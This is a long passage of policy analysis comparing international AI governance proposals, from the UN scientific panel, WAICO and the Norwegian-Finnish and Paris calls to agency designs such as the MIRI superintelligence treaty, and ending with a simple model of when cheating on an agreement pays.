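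The charge is partly right. A central purpose of American policy is to keep China from getting the resources it needs for advanced AI, and the draft letter would have made the group more exclusive. But the group isn't very small, since it includes India, Kazakhstan and most of the large European economies. China also uses its control of critical minerals as leverage and, according to Outlook Business, has considered restricting foreign access to some of its own advanced models.

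Helberg has promised to "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", New India Abroad reports. He meant other countries' rules for American companies, but a data centre owner in Brazil who needs Washington's permission to rent out chips he has paid for could make the same complaint. Brazil would at least have a vote in an international licensing body, whereas under the American rule it has only 60 days to submit comments.

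## What China, the UN and other governments propose

None of the main proposals from other governments in 2025 and 2026 includes a world licensing body for AI. Norway and Finland launched the most ambitious one in September 2026. It asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards for frontier models and help verify that developers meet them. China wants a framework that every country accepts. Singapore has suggested a treaty similar to the UN's climate convention. So far the UN has only a panel of scientists and an annual discussion.

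### China's organization in Shanghai

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the White House published America's AI Action Plan. According to CSIS, China treats the UN as the main place to make rules on AI and ties those rules to narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. The plan proposes cooperation and places no binding duties on other states.

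Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a Shanghai conference that month (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*). WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and is independent of the UN, but its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing.

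The agreement commits WAICO to promoting cooperation and global governance, and to keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Official accounts mention no power to inspect laboratories, punish members or write binding rules. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, so members presumably have some obligations, but these may be limited to paying dues and attending meetings.

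WAICO's legal status is also a little unclear. Agreements of this kind usually take effect only after enough signatories have ratified them, and the number that have ratified this one is not public. Fu Cong still told the Security Council in September that WAICO already existed, and invited more countries to join, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his speech.

WAICO's early work will probably focus more on training and access to technology than on safety. The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also said that AI must stay under human control. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO China's answer to the Global South.

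At the Security Council, Fu called on countries to form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", according to The Irish Times. He did not say whether this would be a treaty or what it would require. Requiring consensus would let either China or the United States block any rule it disliked, so the framework would probably be weak.

Fu wanted countries to give development and security equal weight and to encourage open-source AI. He did not ask anyone to slow down. China and the United States are closer on this point than their speeches suggest, since both want to keep building quickly and neither joined the Norwegian-Finnish initiative.

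### The UN's panel and dialogue

An advisory group proposed both UN bodies in September 2024. It recommended a scientific panel, like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy discussion to draw on the panel's findings. CSIS notes that the group hoped the discussion would work towards a multilateral framework. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, and the United States later voted against the panel's members.

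The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that AI agents' capacity to do software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind.

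Tanner and colleagues report that Bengio and Ressa deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought advice would politicize the evidence. The American charge of overreach is hard to defend because the panel has so far declined even to advise governments. But the report isn't wholly neutral about policy. The panel argued that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act, which a sceptic could fairly call an argument for precaution.

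On September 21, the panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel plans further briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing governance measures work.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting at which governments, companies and researchers discuss safety, gaps between countries and how to make national rules compatible. It does not cover military uses. Its first full session was held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and was open to all 193 UN members. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it.

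The session produced views but no decisions. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable power by 2030. The most informative result may have come from the written submissions that more than 1,500 organizations and governments sent beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize, some participants saw the Geneva session as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

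The United States took part in the dialogue's Geneva meeting after staying away from its launch in September 2025. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at OSTP, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Attending was a small step, and it followed the 2025 Action Plan's instruction to argue the American case inside international bodies.

Neither body can bind a state. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so it may not continue after that.

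Guterres wants more than these two bodies. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that he listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats and welcomed the Norwegian-Finnish idea of a new institution. But only member states can create such an institution by treaty, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

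### The Norwegian-Finnish call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their initiative on September 21, 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the text and lists the first signatories. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, along with leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

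The signatories asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and for independent evaluations that give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. A company cannot make a test mandatory for its competitors, so governments would have to write this into law. Such a law would be a real change for the United States. An order Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but the scheme is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing.

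Governments should develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. The US-China channel would do some of this for those two countries.

The signatories also asked UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The standards could be voluntary or binding. The institution could enable verification by sending its own inspectors, or just by supplying methods and training to national regulators. Convening states only means calling a meeting. If a company built a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the institution could call governments together to discuss it, but nothing in the text would let it stop the release.

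Støre probably has the strong reading in mind, since he compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, from the Swiss site cash.ch, describes an institution that sets binding standards and carries out checks, though neither is in the call's text. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency and defines no thresholds.

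Critics have also attacked the call as too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, told the news agency AWP that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants governments to enforce existing EU law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Like Trump, he thinks existing laws can deal with much of the problem, but he wants far harsher penalties.

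Several signatories, including Australia and Singapore, also belong to Pax Silica, so they evidently don't regard American chips and models as a substitute for shared safety rules. Kazakhstan, already a member of both Pax Silica and WAICO, also backed the call. Joining all three is easier because none of them requires much of its participants.

### Singapore's climate model

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on September 27 that countries should explore "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards" and may also need an institution to set common technical standards for AI. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves detailed rules to later protocols.

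Countries might begin with a convention in which they promise to test dangerous models and report serious accidents, without specifying which models to test or how soon to report. They would then meet regularly and negotiate protocols on particular subjects. One protocol could set deadlines for incident reports, and another could require companies to secure model weights against theft. Each protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, so the United States could join the convention and refuse every protocol.

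This approach lets governments start negotiating before they agree on the difficult parts. It may also keep them negotiating for decades, as critics of climate diplomacy would point out. Balakrishnan's model is also unlikely to persuade Trump, who in January 2026 ordered the United States to leave the climate convention.

### France, the EU, Britain and India

France did not sign the September call at first. On November 9, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that ten AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta did not. Bessent took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China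 signed.

The signatories want to develop common methods for testing frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in one place. They also plan better early warnings of serious incidents and will study a new mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promised to provide ways to shut down their systems. Governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). This addresses a gap in the American case, because foreigners harmed by an American system cannot vote in American elections but might be able to claim compensation.

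None of this is binding. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau says he doesn't object to the text but that it won't work without regulators to follow it up.

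Washington could have accepted most of the Paris Call without departing from its own principles. The signatories would build on the testing network that the United States helped found, and the American companies signed voluntarily. But the promise to study an international mechanism and the emphasis on a regulatory framework may have put the administration off.

The EU's existing rules go further than those of other governments. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine foreign companies that sell in Europe. The EU's 27 members therefore already share an authority with binding powers. The EU asks for less internationally, and in Geneva its representative stressed the need for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. It has also postponed the Act's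 duties for high-risk uses by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note.

Britain joined the United States in refusing to endorse the Paris summit declaration of February 2025, but for almost the opposite reason. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Miliband's call for a single set of global standards, in a speech in September 2026, is consistent with that complaint. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and promised to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Yet Britain was not on the first list of signatories in September and did not sign in Paris.

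India has mostly asked for access to AI. It co-hosted the 2025 Paris summit and signed its declaration. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), the declaration calls for a "global dialogue" on governance and warns against concentrated markets. A year later India hosted the New Delhi summit, where the US and China accepted a voluntary text. India was not among the first signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call, so its position is closer to favoring dialogue and voluntary standards than to favoring an agency.

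Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). When reporters asked his AI minister whether Canada was leading that effort, the minister pointed to domestic legislation.

The table places each position among the six forms of governance.

| Position | What it would create or continue | Form of governance | Could it bind a state? |
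|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Talks and a warning channel with China; no global authority | Dialogue; incident warning | No |
| China's UN framework | A framework that all states accept; content undecided | Anything from dialogue to a treaty | Only with that state's consent |
| WAICO | An organization in Shanghai for cooperation and training | Dialogue, perhaps shared standards | No known power over members' AI laws |
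| UN scientific panel | Reports by 40 experts | Evidence for dialogue | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | An annual meeting, so far agreed until 2027 | Dialogue | No |
| Norwegian-Finnish call | Testing, shared incident reports and perhaps an institution | Incident warning and shared standards; an agency with inspectors on the strong reading | Not by itself; a later treaty could |
| Singapore | A framework convention and a standards institution | Treaty that each state enforces itself; shared standards | Yes, if it ratifies |
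| Paris Call | Common tests, early warnings and a study of a new mechanism | Incident warning; shared standards | No |
| European Union | Its own AI Act, plus support for the Norwegian-Finnish call | A common authority inside the EU; as for the call abroad | EU members only |
| Britain | A single set of global principles and standards | Shared standards | Undecided |
| India | Global dialogue and wider access to AI | Dialogue; voluntary standards | No |

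### Which American objections fit

Kratsios's warning about drift applies best to Singapore's proposal for a framework convention. Governments choose such a convention because they expect to add stricter rules later through protocols, so a government that opposes those rules has some reason to stay out from the start. Even if it joined and refused every protocol, its diplomats would face pressure at each meeting to accept them.

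The American objection also applies fairly to the institution Norway and Finland proposed, at least if it would resemble the IAEA, to which Støre compared it. The Irish Times wrote that the proposal sounds something like the "globalist scheme of control" that the Americans warn against. Inspectors who answer to an international board would raise Kratsios's concern about officials whom American voters cannot remove. But the signatories asked only to explore the idea, and Washington could have joined the discussion and argued for a weaker version.

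Other governments have proposed very little that could be called "centralized control." The phrase doesn't fit a panel that refuses to recommend policies or a declaration that companies sign voluntarily, and no proposal in the table includes a body that licenses or forbids models. The American objection to such a body may well be sound, but so far outside experts have discussed the idea and governments have not proposed it.

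### Motives on each side

CSIS argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as an opportunity to weaken American leadership and gain soft power. There is good evidence for this, as Chinese speakers at the UN regularly combine appeals for cooperation with attacks on export controls. In 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard", and Xi said in Shanghai that countries should not stretch the idea of national security. A UN text that adopted this language would help Beijing obtain chips, whether or not it improved safety. WAICO also lets China offer a forum of its own outside the UN, where Washington has a veto in the most powerful body, the Security Council.

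Countries that work with China can be pursuing their own interests. Governments told the UN that capacity-building was their first priority, and training places are clearly useful to a state with few engineers. CSIS says China's heavy investment in international standards bodies has had mixed results. China would gain influence more easily if the United States were absent.

The best evidence for the opposite charge, that the United States is protecting its lead, is what Trump told reporters after meeting Xi in September, "When you’re leading, you don’t open it up to each other". The United States has three quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so it has an obvious interest in keeping that power free of outside rules. It could still be right that a particular institution would be slow or unaccountable.

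The September call also serves the interests of most governments that backed it. They have no leading frontier developer, so they would gain a say over American and Chinese companies with little effect on their own. Canada is a partial exception, because Carney signed both declarations even though he has announced a $1.6 billion investment in the AI company Cohere.

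## Proposals for an international AI agency

Researchers, campaigners and at least one AI company have described international bodies that could license or forbid AI models. Other, much milder designs range from a committee of scientists to a treaty under which an American and a Chinese inspector must both sign off before a company in any member state starts a large training run.

One early proposal gives some support to Kratsios's worry about drift. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes an International AI Organization designed to start as a forum for policy debate and, if enough states supported it, take on a growing role in regulation. The paper concludes that an organization with binding powers to legislate, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would suit the task best.

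### Scientists, standards, access and a laboratory

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible institutions into four models. Its eleven authors included Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper does not recommend building all four, and it describes what could go wrong with each.

The mildest model is a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would assess the technology's risks and benefits for governments but have no power over anyone. The UN's scientific panel now does much of this work. It does not recommend policies, which matches a rule that Ho and colleagues suggested borrowing from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), that reports should inform policy without prescribing it. They thought that a smaller and less official panel might sometimes work better, because research on the risks of advanced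 AI was thin in 2023, whereas the IPCC's latest assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and because national interests may shape the findings if governments nominate the experts.

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and help national regulators apply them. It might also check compliance in three increasingly intrusive ways. Governments could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organization could examine each country's laws and how well officials enforce them. Or it could look for large data centres and send inspectors. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder with each step. States might join to get access to AI models or compute, or because members would restrict imports from countries that stayed out. Penalties may not always be necessary. Many countries that are not full members of the Financial Action Task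 Force still follow its anti-money-laundering standards because they think the standards serve their own interests.

The third model, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or build advanced systems and supply them to countries that could not otherwise afford them, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. Countries might have to accept safety rules in return. The Collaborative would offer something similar to Trump's AI export programme, but its members would control the supply together. The main danger is that a system that can find and repair flaws in a power grid's software can also help someone attack the grid.

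Finally, an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together in a joint laboratory, like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. It would work to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse, and would have no regulatory role. It would have its own engineers and compute, and would negotiate access to companies' models. Ho and colleagues expected governments already worried about the risks, such as those of the United States and Britain at the time, to start it with the leading companies and civil society groups.

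Companies might refuse to give the laboratory access to their models for fear that its staff would copy them. This problem is partly manageable, because researchers can design safety tests by querying a model without having its weights. Those who study a model's inner workings do need the weights, but they can often use an older model. It is harder to say whether safety researchers would achieve more in a separate laboratory than inside the companies that build the systems.

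### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail one kind of standards body, also called an International AI Organization, that would certify countries, not companies or individual models. Member states would agree on minimum standards. Each would write them into its own law and appoint a regulator to supervise its companies. The organization would audit both the law and the regulator.

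The closest precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The agency cannot ground aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration already uses its standards to assess other countries' oversight. If a country falls short, the FAA can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the EU have related policies.

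For AI, members would ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI from those countries was used in the supply chain. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips. In the stricter version, a country must put the trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. Trager and colleagues argue that this would make punishment automatic, so states would have to act together to prevent it. Usually, states have to act together to punish one that breaks the rules, and each is tempted to leave it to the others.

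The import ban looks difficult to apply. A customs officer can see where an aircraft comes from, but not whether engineers designed a car with help from an uncertified country's model. Trager and colleagues note that there are ways to mark digital goods and trace their origin, but these would help less when a model contributed only advice. A ban on chip exports would be simpler to apply, since few companies make the chips.

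*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, describes a regime that a few major countries could start, with trade pressure drawing in the rest. The organization's board would include countries with and without frontier developers, as well as people from technical and civil society groups. The organization would have no say over AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager, Kreps and Harack expect arms control to be slower and think civilian rules could serve as a trial run. But the exclusion leaves a large gap, because a government could take over a risky project and call it military.

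### Inspectors for the most powerful systems

In May 2023, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. They proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models.

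The power to restrict deployment would go beyond the IAEA's role, which is mostly to inspect and report. The post does not say which states would belong to the agency, how they would vote or what would happen to a company that disobeyed. It suggests that companies could first adopt some of the requirements voluntarily and that individual countries could then impose them. The agency would deal only with existential risk, and governments would still decide matters such as what an AI may say. Developers of less capable models would need no licence or audit.

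OpenAI also mentioned two ways to coordinate the leading projects. Governments could merge many of them into a joint project, or everyone could agree, with the new agency's backing, to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. The second idea requires agreeing on what a percentage gain in capability means and measuring capability well enough to tell, for example, a 20% gain from a 40% one.

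*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an International AI Agency that would set standards and check compliance, so that states need not fear being undercut by others with laxer rules. States could first let the agency monitor data centres remotely, using cryptography to protect secrets, and admit its auditors later. The paper recommends starting with pilot projects because inspections could spread the information they are meant to protect.

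In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes that an international agency enforce limits on AI computation. The United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would negotiate a treaty. AI chips would report how much computation they perform directly to the agency and to their custodian, who would also have to report the figures to the authorities in its home country. The agency and the signatories would agree on the limits, which would become law in each signatory country. The agency could lower them later if better algorithms made the same amount of computation more dangerous. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips.

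The proposals in both papers rely on chips that can report on themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines which hardware controls would suit which purposes, and finds that a national regulator and a treaty body need substantially different controls. It also cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips.

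### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most drastic design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty article by article. It is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using today's models. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and offer the text in case that changes.

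The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. Other countries could join the treaty, and the council might admit some of them later. If the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the authors think the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the two powers need the other countries as well.

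The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that a developer can use to train a model.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must approve; the technical body may monitor |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, unless the technical body makes an exception |
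| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

These limits are low. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Some developers have released the weights of such models, so Scher and colleagues do not try to stop people from using them, only from training them much further.

To enforce the limits, governments would move large groups of AI chips into facilities that they declare to the technical body. The rule covers any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is set so that an owner of a smaller cluster could not easily break the main limit unnoticed. At full speed, 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.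 Governments would have 120 days to find and register the larger clusters, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

Limits on computation would not work for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the necessary computation falls by two-thirds every year. To keep the same level of control, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then be looking for single chips, and eventually for home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research into better AI algorithms, which is probably its most unusual demand and one the authors say they dislike.

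Countries outside the treaty would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means. That wording seems broad enough to include sabotage or military force. The halt would end only when certain conditions were met, possibly including years of success in making AI systems do what people intend.

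### One training run under two designs

Suppose a company in Canada plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and Canada belongs to whichever scheme is in force. Trager and his co-authors leave the standards to later negotiation, so this example assumes that members of their organization require a licence for runs above 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than that amount pose systemic risks.

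Under the certification design, the company applies to a Canadian regulator. Officials examine its security and its plans for testing the model, then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Foreign officials take no part in the decision, and the company does not have to show them its code.

If the international organization finds at its next audit of Canada that the regulator approved the run without checking anything, Canada can lose its certificate. Other members then stop buying Canadian goods that depend on Canadian AI and stop selling Canada chips. This threat gives Ottawa a strong reason to supervise properly, but the company may have trained and released the model before the audit. The penalty also hurts exporters who had nothing to do with the run.

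If the careless regulator were American, other members would face a harder choice, because they might depend on American models and chips more than the United States depended on their markets. Certification puts the most pressure on the countries that would suffer most from losing trade, and these usually do not have frontier developers.

Under the MIRI draft, the planned run is 50 times over the limit, so the company cannot lawfully start it. The technical body can make exceptions, such as for medical technology, but either the United States or China can veto them.

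The company might cut the run to 5 × 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s would take about a year to do this, so the company will want a larger cluster, which means it must use a declared facility. The Canadian government reports the plan to the technical body, along with all training code and data and an estimate of the total computation. The body's staff examine these under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the data centre to check that the company uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must approve in writing before training starts, and either can refuse or demand changes.

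During the training run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. If the company trains in secret and another member finds out, that member must report it. The company then has to stop until the technical body allows it to resume.

The MIRI draft would allow a dangerous training run to be stopped before it starts. The certification design would allow this only if the national regulator does its job. But the MIRI draft also gives two foreign governments a veto over a Canadian company. An American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature for the same run, and a Chinese company would need an American inspector's.

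### What the companies ask for now

Among AI companies, OpenAI's 2023 post remains the clearest request for an international agency with binding powers. Altman seems to have asked for less at the Security Council in September 2026, when he and Amodei called for common international standards. Amodei also suggested a ban on AI-designed biological weapons, which would need no new agency. A News reports that both men said no single actor should dominate AI and urged countries to cooperate, but it mentions no request for a body that could bind states or companies. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published earlier that month, also calls for global cooperation, which need not mean an agency. Both men may still want national governments to make the common standards binding by writing them into law.

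### Objections that apply whoever leads in AI

Some people oppose a global AI agency for reasons unrelated to American interests. Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that one agency could not cope with problems as different as autonomous weapons, surveillance and poor countries' lack of access to AI. These problems belong to arms control, human rights and development respectively, and each field already has its own institutions. Nabil wants existing UN agencies to handle the AI problems in their own fields, mainly through voluntary frameworks.

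This is a good objection to an agency for AI in general, but most designers have tried to propose something narrower. OpenAI limited its proposed agency to existential risk, and MIRI's draft treaty deals with superintelligence. Ho and colleagues agree that a governance organization should focus on advanced systems that pose global risks. They admit that the boundary is hard to draw, because a frontier model may be obsolete and in wide use a year later.

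However, a narrow mandate strengthens another of Nabil's objections. Rival governments broadly agreed that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous, but experts still dispute whether AI poses an existential risk. A government that doesn't believe in this risk will see no use for an agency that handles nothing else. Scher and colleagues answer that governments should act even if the chance of extinction is only 10%, since they take strict precautions against far less likely disasters in the nuclear industry. This is persuasive if 10% is roughly right, but a sceptic will question the estimate. A scientific commission could narrow the disagreement, but it might not do so in time.

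Nabil also doubts the nuclear comparison because nuclear energy needs reactors and fissile material, whereas much of what AI developers need is digital, such as data, algorithms and trained models. The MIRI paper counters that training a frontier model still takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can find. Inspectors may be able to monitor the training of a large model, but they can't find every copy once its weights are public.

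Critics also worry that an agency strong enough to stop superintelligence could abuse its power. It would track chips and monitor training runs and researchers, and a government could use the same tools against its opponents. OpenAI warned in a 2023 post that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime". Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty carries some of this risk but think the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people could control the world's most powerful technology. They suggest limiting the treaty's risk through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control.

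Their comparison holds only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. If it is far off, the treaty creates new surveillance powers to prevent something that was not imminent. The Executive Council also concentrates power, because it gives the US and Chinese governments a permanent advantage over everyone else. The certification design avoids most of this problem by leaving enforcement to national regulators, but it is much less able to stop a determined state.

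Fixed thresholds also go out of date. MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, set the main limit a little below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and was close to the state of the art that August. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, a developer could by now build a model about as capable as DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the limit. MIRI allowed for some such progress, but the margin shrinks every year that governments wait.

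Aguirre proposes letting the agency lower its limits. MIRI's draft does the same, and in an emergency it lets the head of the technical body change them immediately for up to 30 days. After that, the Executive Council must agree. This is fast for a treaty, but it deals only with gradual progress. A sudden discovery could make small training runs dangerous before anyone noticed. By one estimate that MIRI cites, the invention of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. MIRI would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

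### Which designs Washington could accept

A scientific commission and a joint laboratory come closest to meeting the American objections, because neither would make rules. Even so, the United States has not supported the UN's scientific panel. A laboratory might have a better chance of winning its support if it grew out of the testing network the United States already belongs to and did not involve the UN.

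Under certification, Congress would write the law and an American agency would apply it, much as Kratsios recommends. But the law would have to meet a minimum standard that other countries had helped set, and American trade would be under threat if it didn't. If the founding members left China out, they would remove the fear of a rival on the board, though they would also leave the other leading AI power outside the rules.

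The MIRI draft conflicts most directly with American policy, and it acknowledges that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". In return, it would give Washington a veto over large training runs inside China, which export controls cannot provide. A president who feared Chinese superintelligence more than he valued American freedom of action might be tempted by that exchange, but Trump has shown no sign of interest in it.

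The table leaves out the American arguments that existing laws are enough and that the warnings are exaggerated. Anyone who accepts these arguments has little reason to want any of these bodies, except perhaps the Collaborative, which would also spread useful technology. "Partly" means the answer depends on details the designers left open, or the design addresses only part of the objection.

| Design | Do Americans keep control of their own rules? | Can it keep pace with the technology? | Does it avoid giving rivals power over US companies? | Is it unlikely to grow into a global authority? |
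|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific commission (Ho and colleagues) | Yes | Partly; reports can lag | Yes | Partly; its findings could support calls for rules |
| Standards organization (Ho and colleagues) | Partly; depends on how it monitors | Partly; needs faster expert bodies | Partly; depends on membership | No |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Yes, unless access depends on accepting rules | Partly; depends on funds and companies' help | Partly; rivals could gain technology | Partly |
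| Joint safety laboratory (Ho and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if companies give it access | Partly; models could leak | Yes |
| Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues) | Partly; Congress legislates to a shared minimum | Partly; national regulators can act quickly | Partly; depends on the founders and the board | No |
| Inspectorate (OpenAI, 2023) | No, above the threshold | Partly; no procedure given | Partly; no voting rules given | No; it would be one from the start |
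| Agency with compute limits (Aguirre) | No, above the limit | Partly; it can lower the limit | No; China helps set the limit | No; it would be one from the start |
| Treaty against superintelligence (MIRI) | No | Partly; emergency changes for 30 days | No; China has a veto | No; it would be one from the start |

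## Whether agreements hold without inspection

Agency designs conflict most with American policy when they rely on inspectors. If promises alone could restrain dangerous AI, the United States would lose little by refusing inspection. Whether promises are enough depends on how much a government would gain by breaking one and how likely other governments are to find out.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a government has promised not to build something and is considering building it in secret. If the other parties don't detect this, the government gains g. If they do, it loses L through sanctions, lost trade or the collapse of the agreement. When the chance of detection is p, the average gain from cheating is (1 − p) × g − p × L, which is negative when p is greater than g/(g + L).

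| Promise (invented figures) | Gain g | Loss L | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary limit | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| A limit on superintelligence, large prize | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| A limit on superintelligence, huge prize | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| A warning after an accident | 1 | 20 | 5% |

Inspectors can miss most violations of the ordinary limit and still deter cheating, but as the prize for cheating grows, they have to catch nearly every violation. The other parties could raise the penalty instead. For a prize of 100, they would need a penalty of 200 to bring the chance of detection required for deterrence back to one third, and there is a limit to how hard anyone can punish the United States or China. Sanctions also might not matter to a country that already controls a superintelligence, so the other parties have to find the project before it finishes.

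The longer a secret project runs, the more likely it is to be discovered. If the chance of discovery is 20% each year, it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, over three years.

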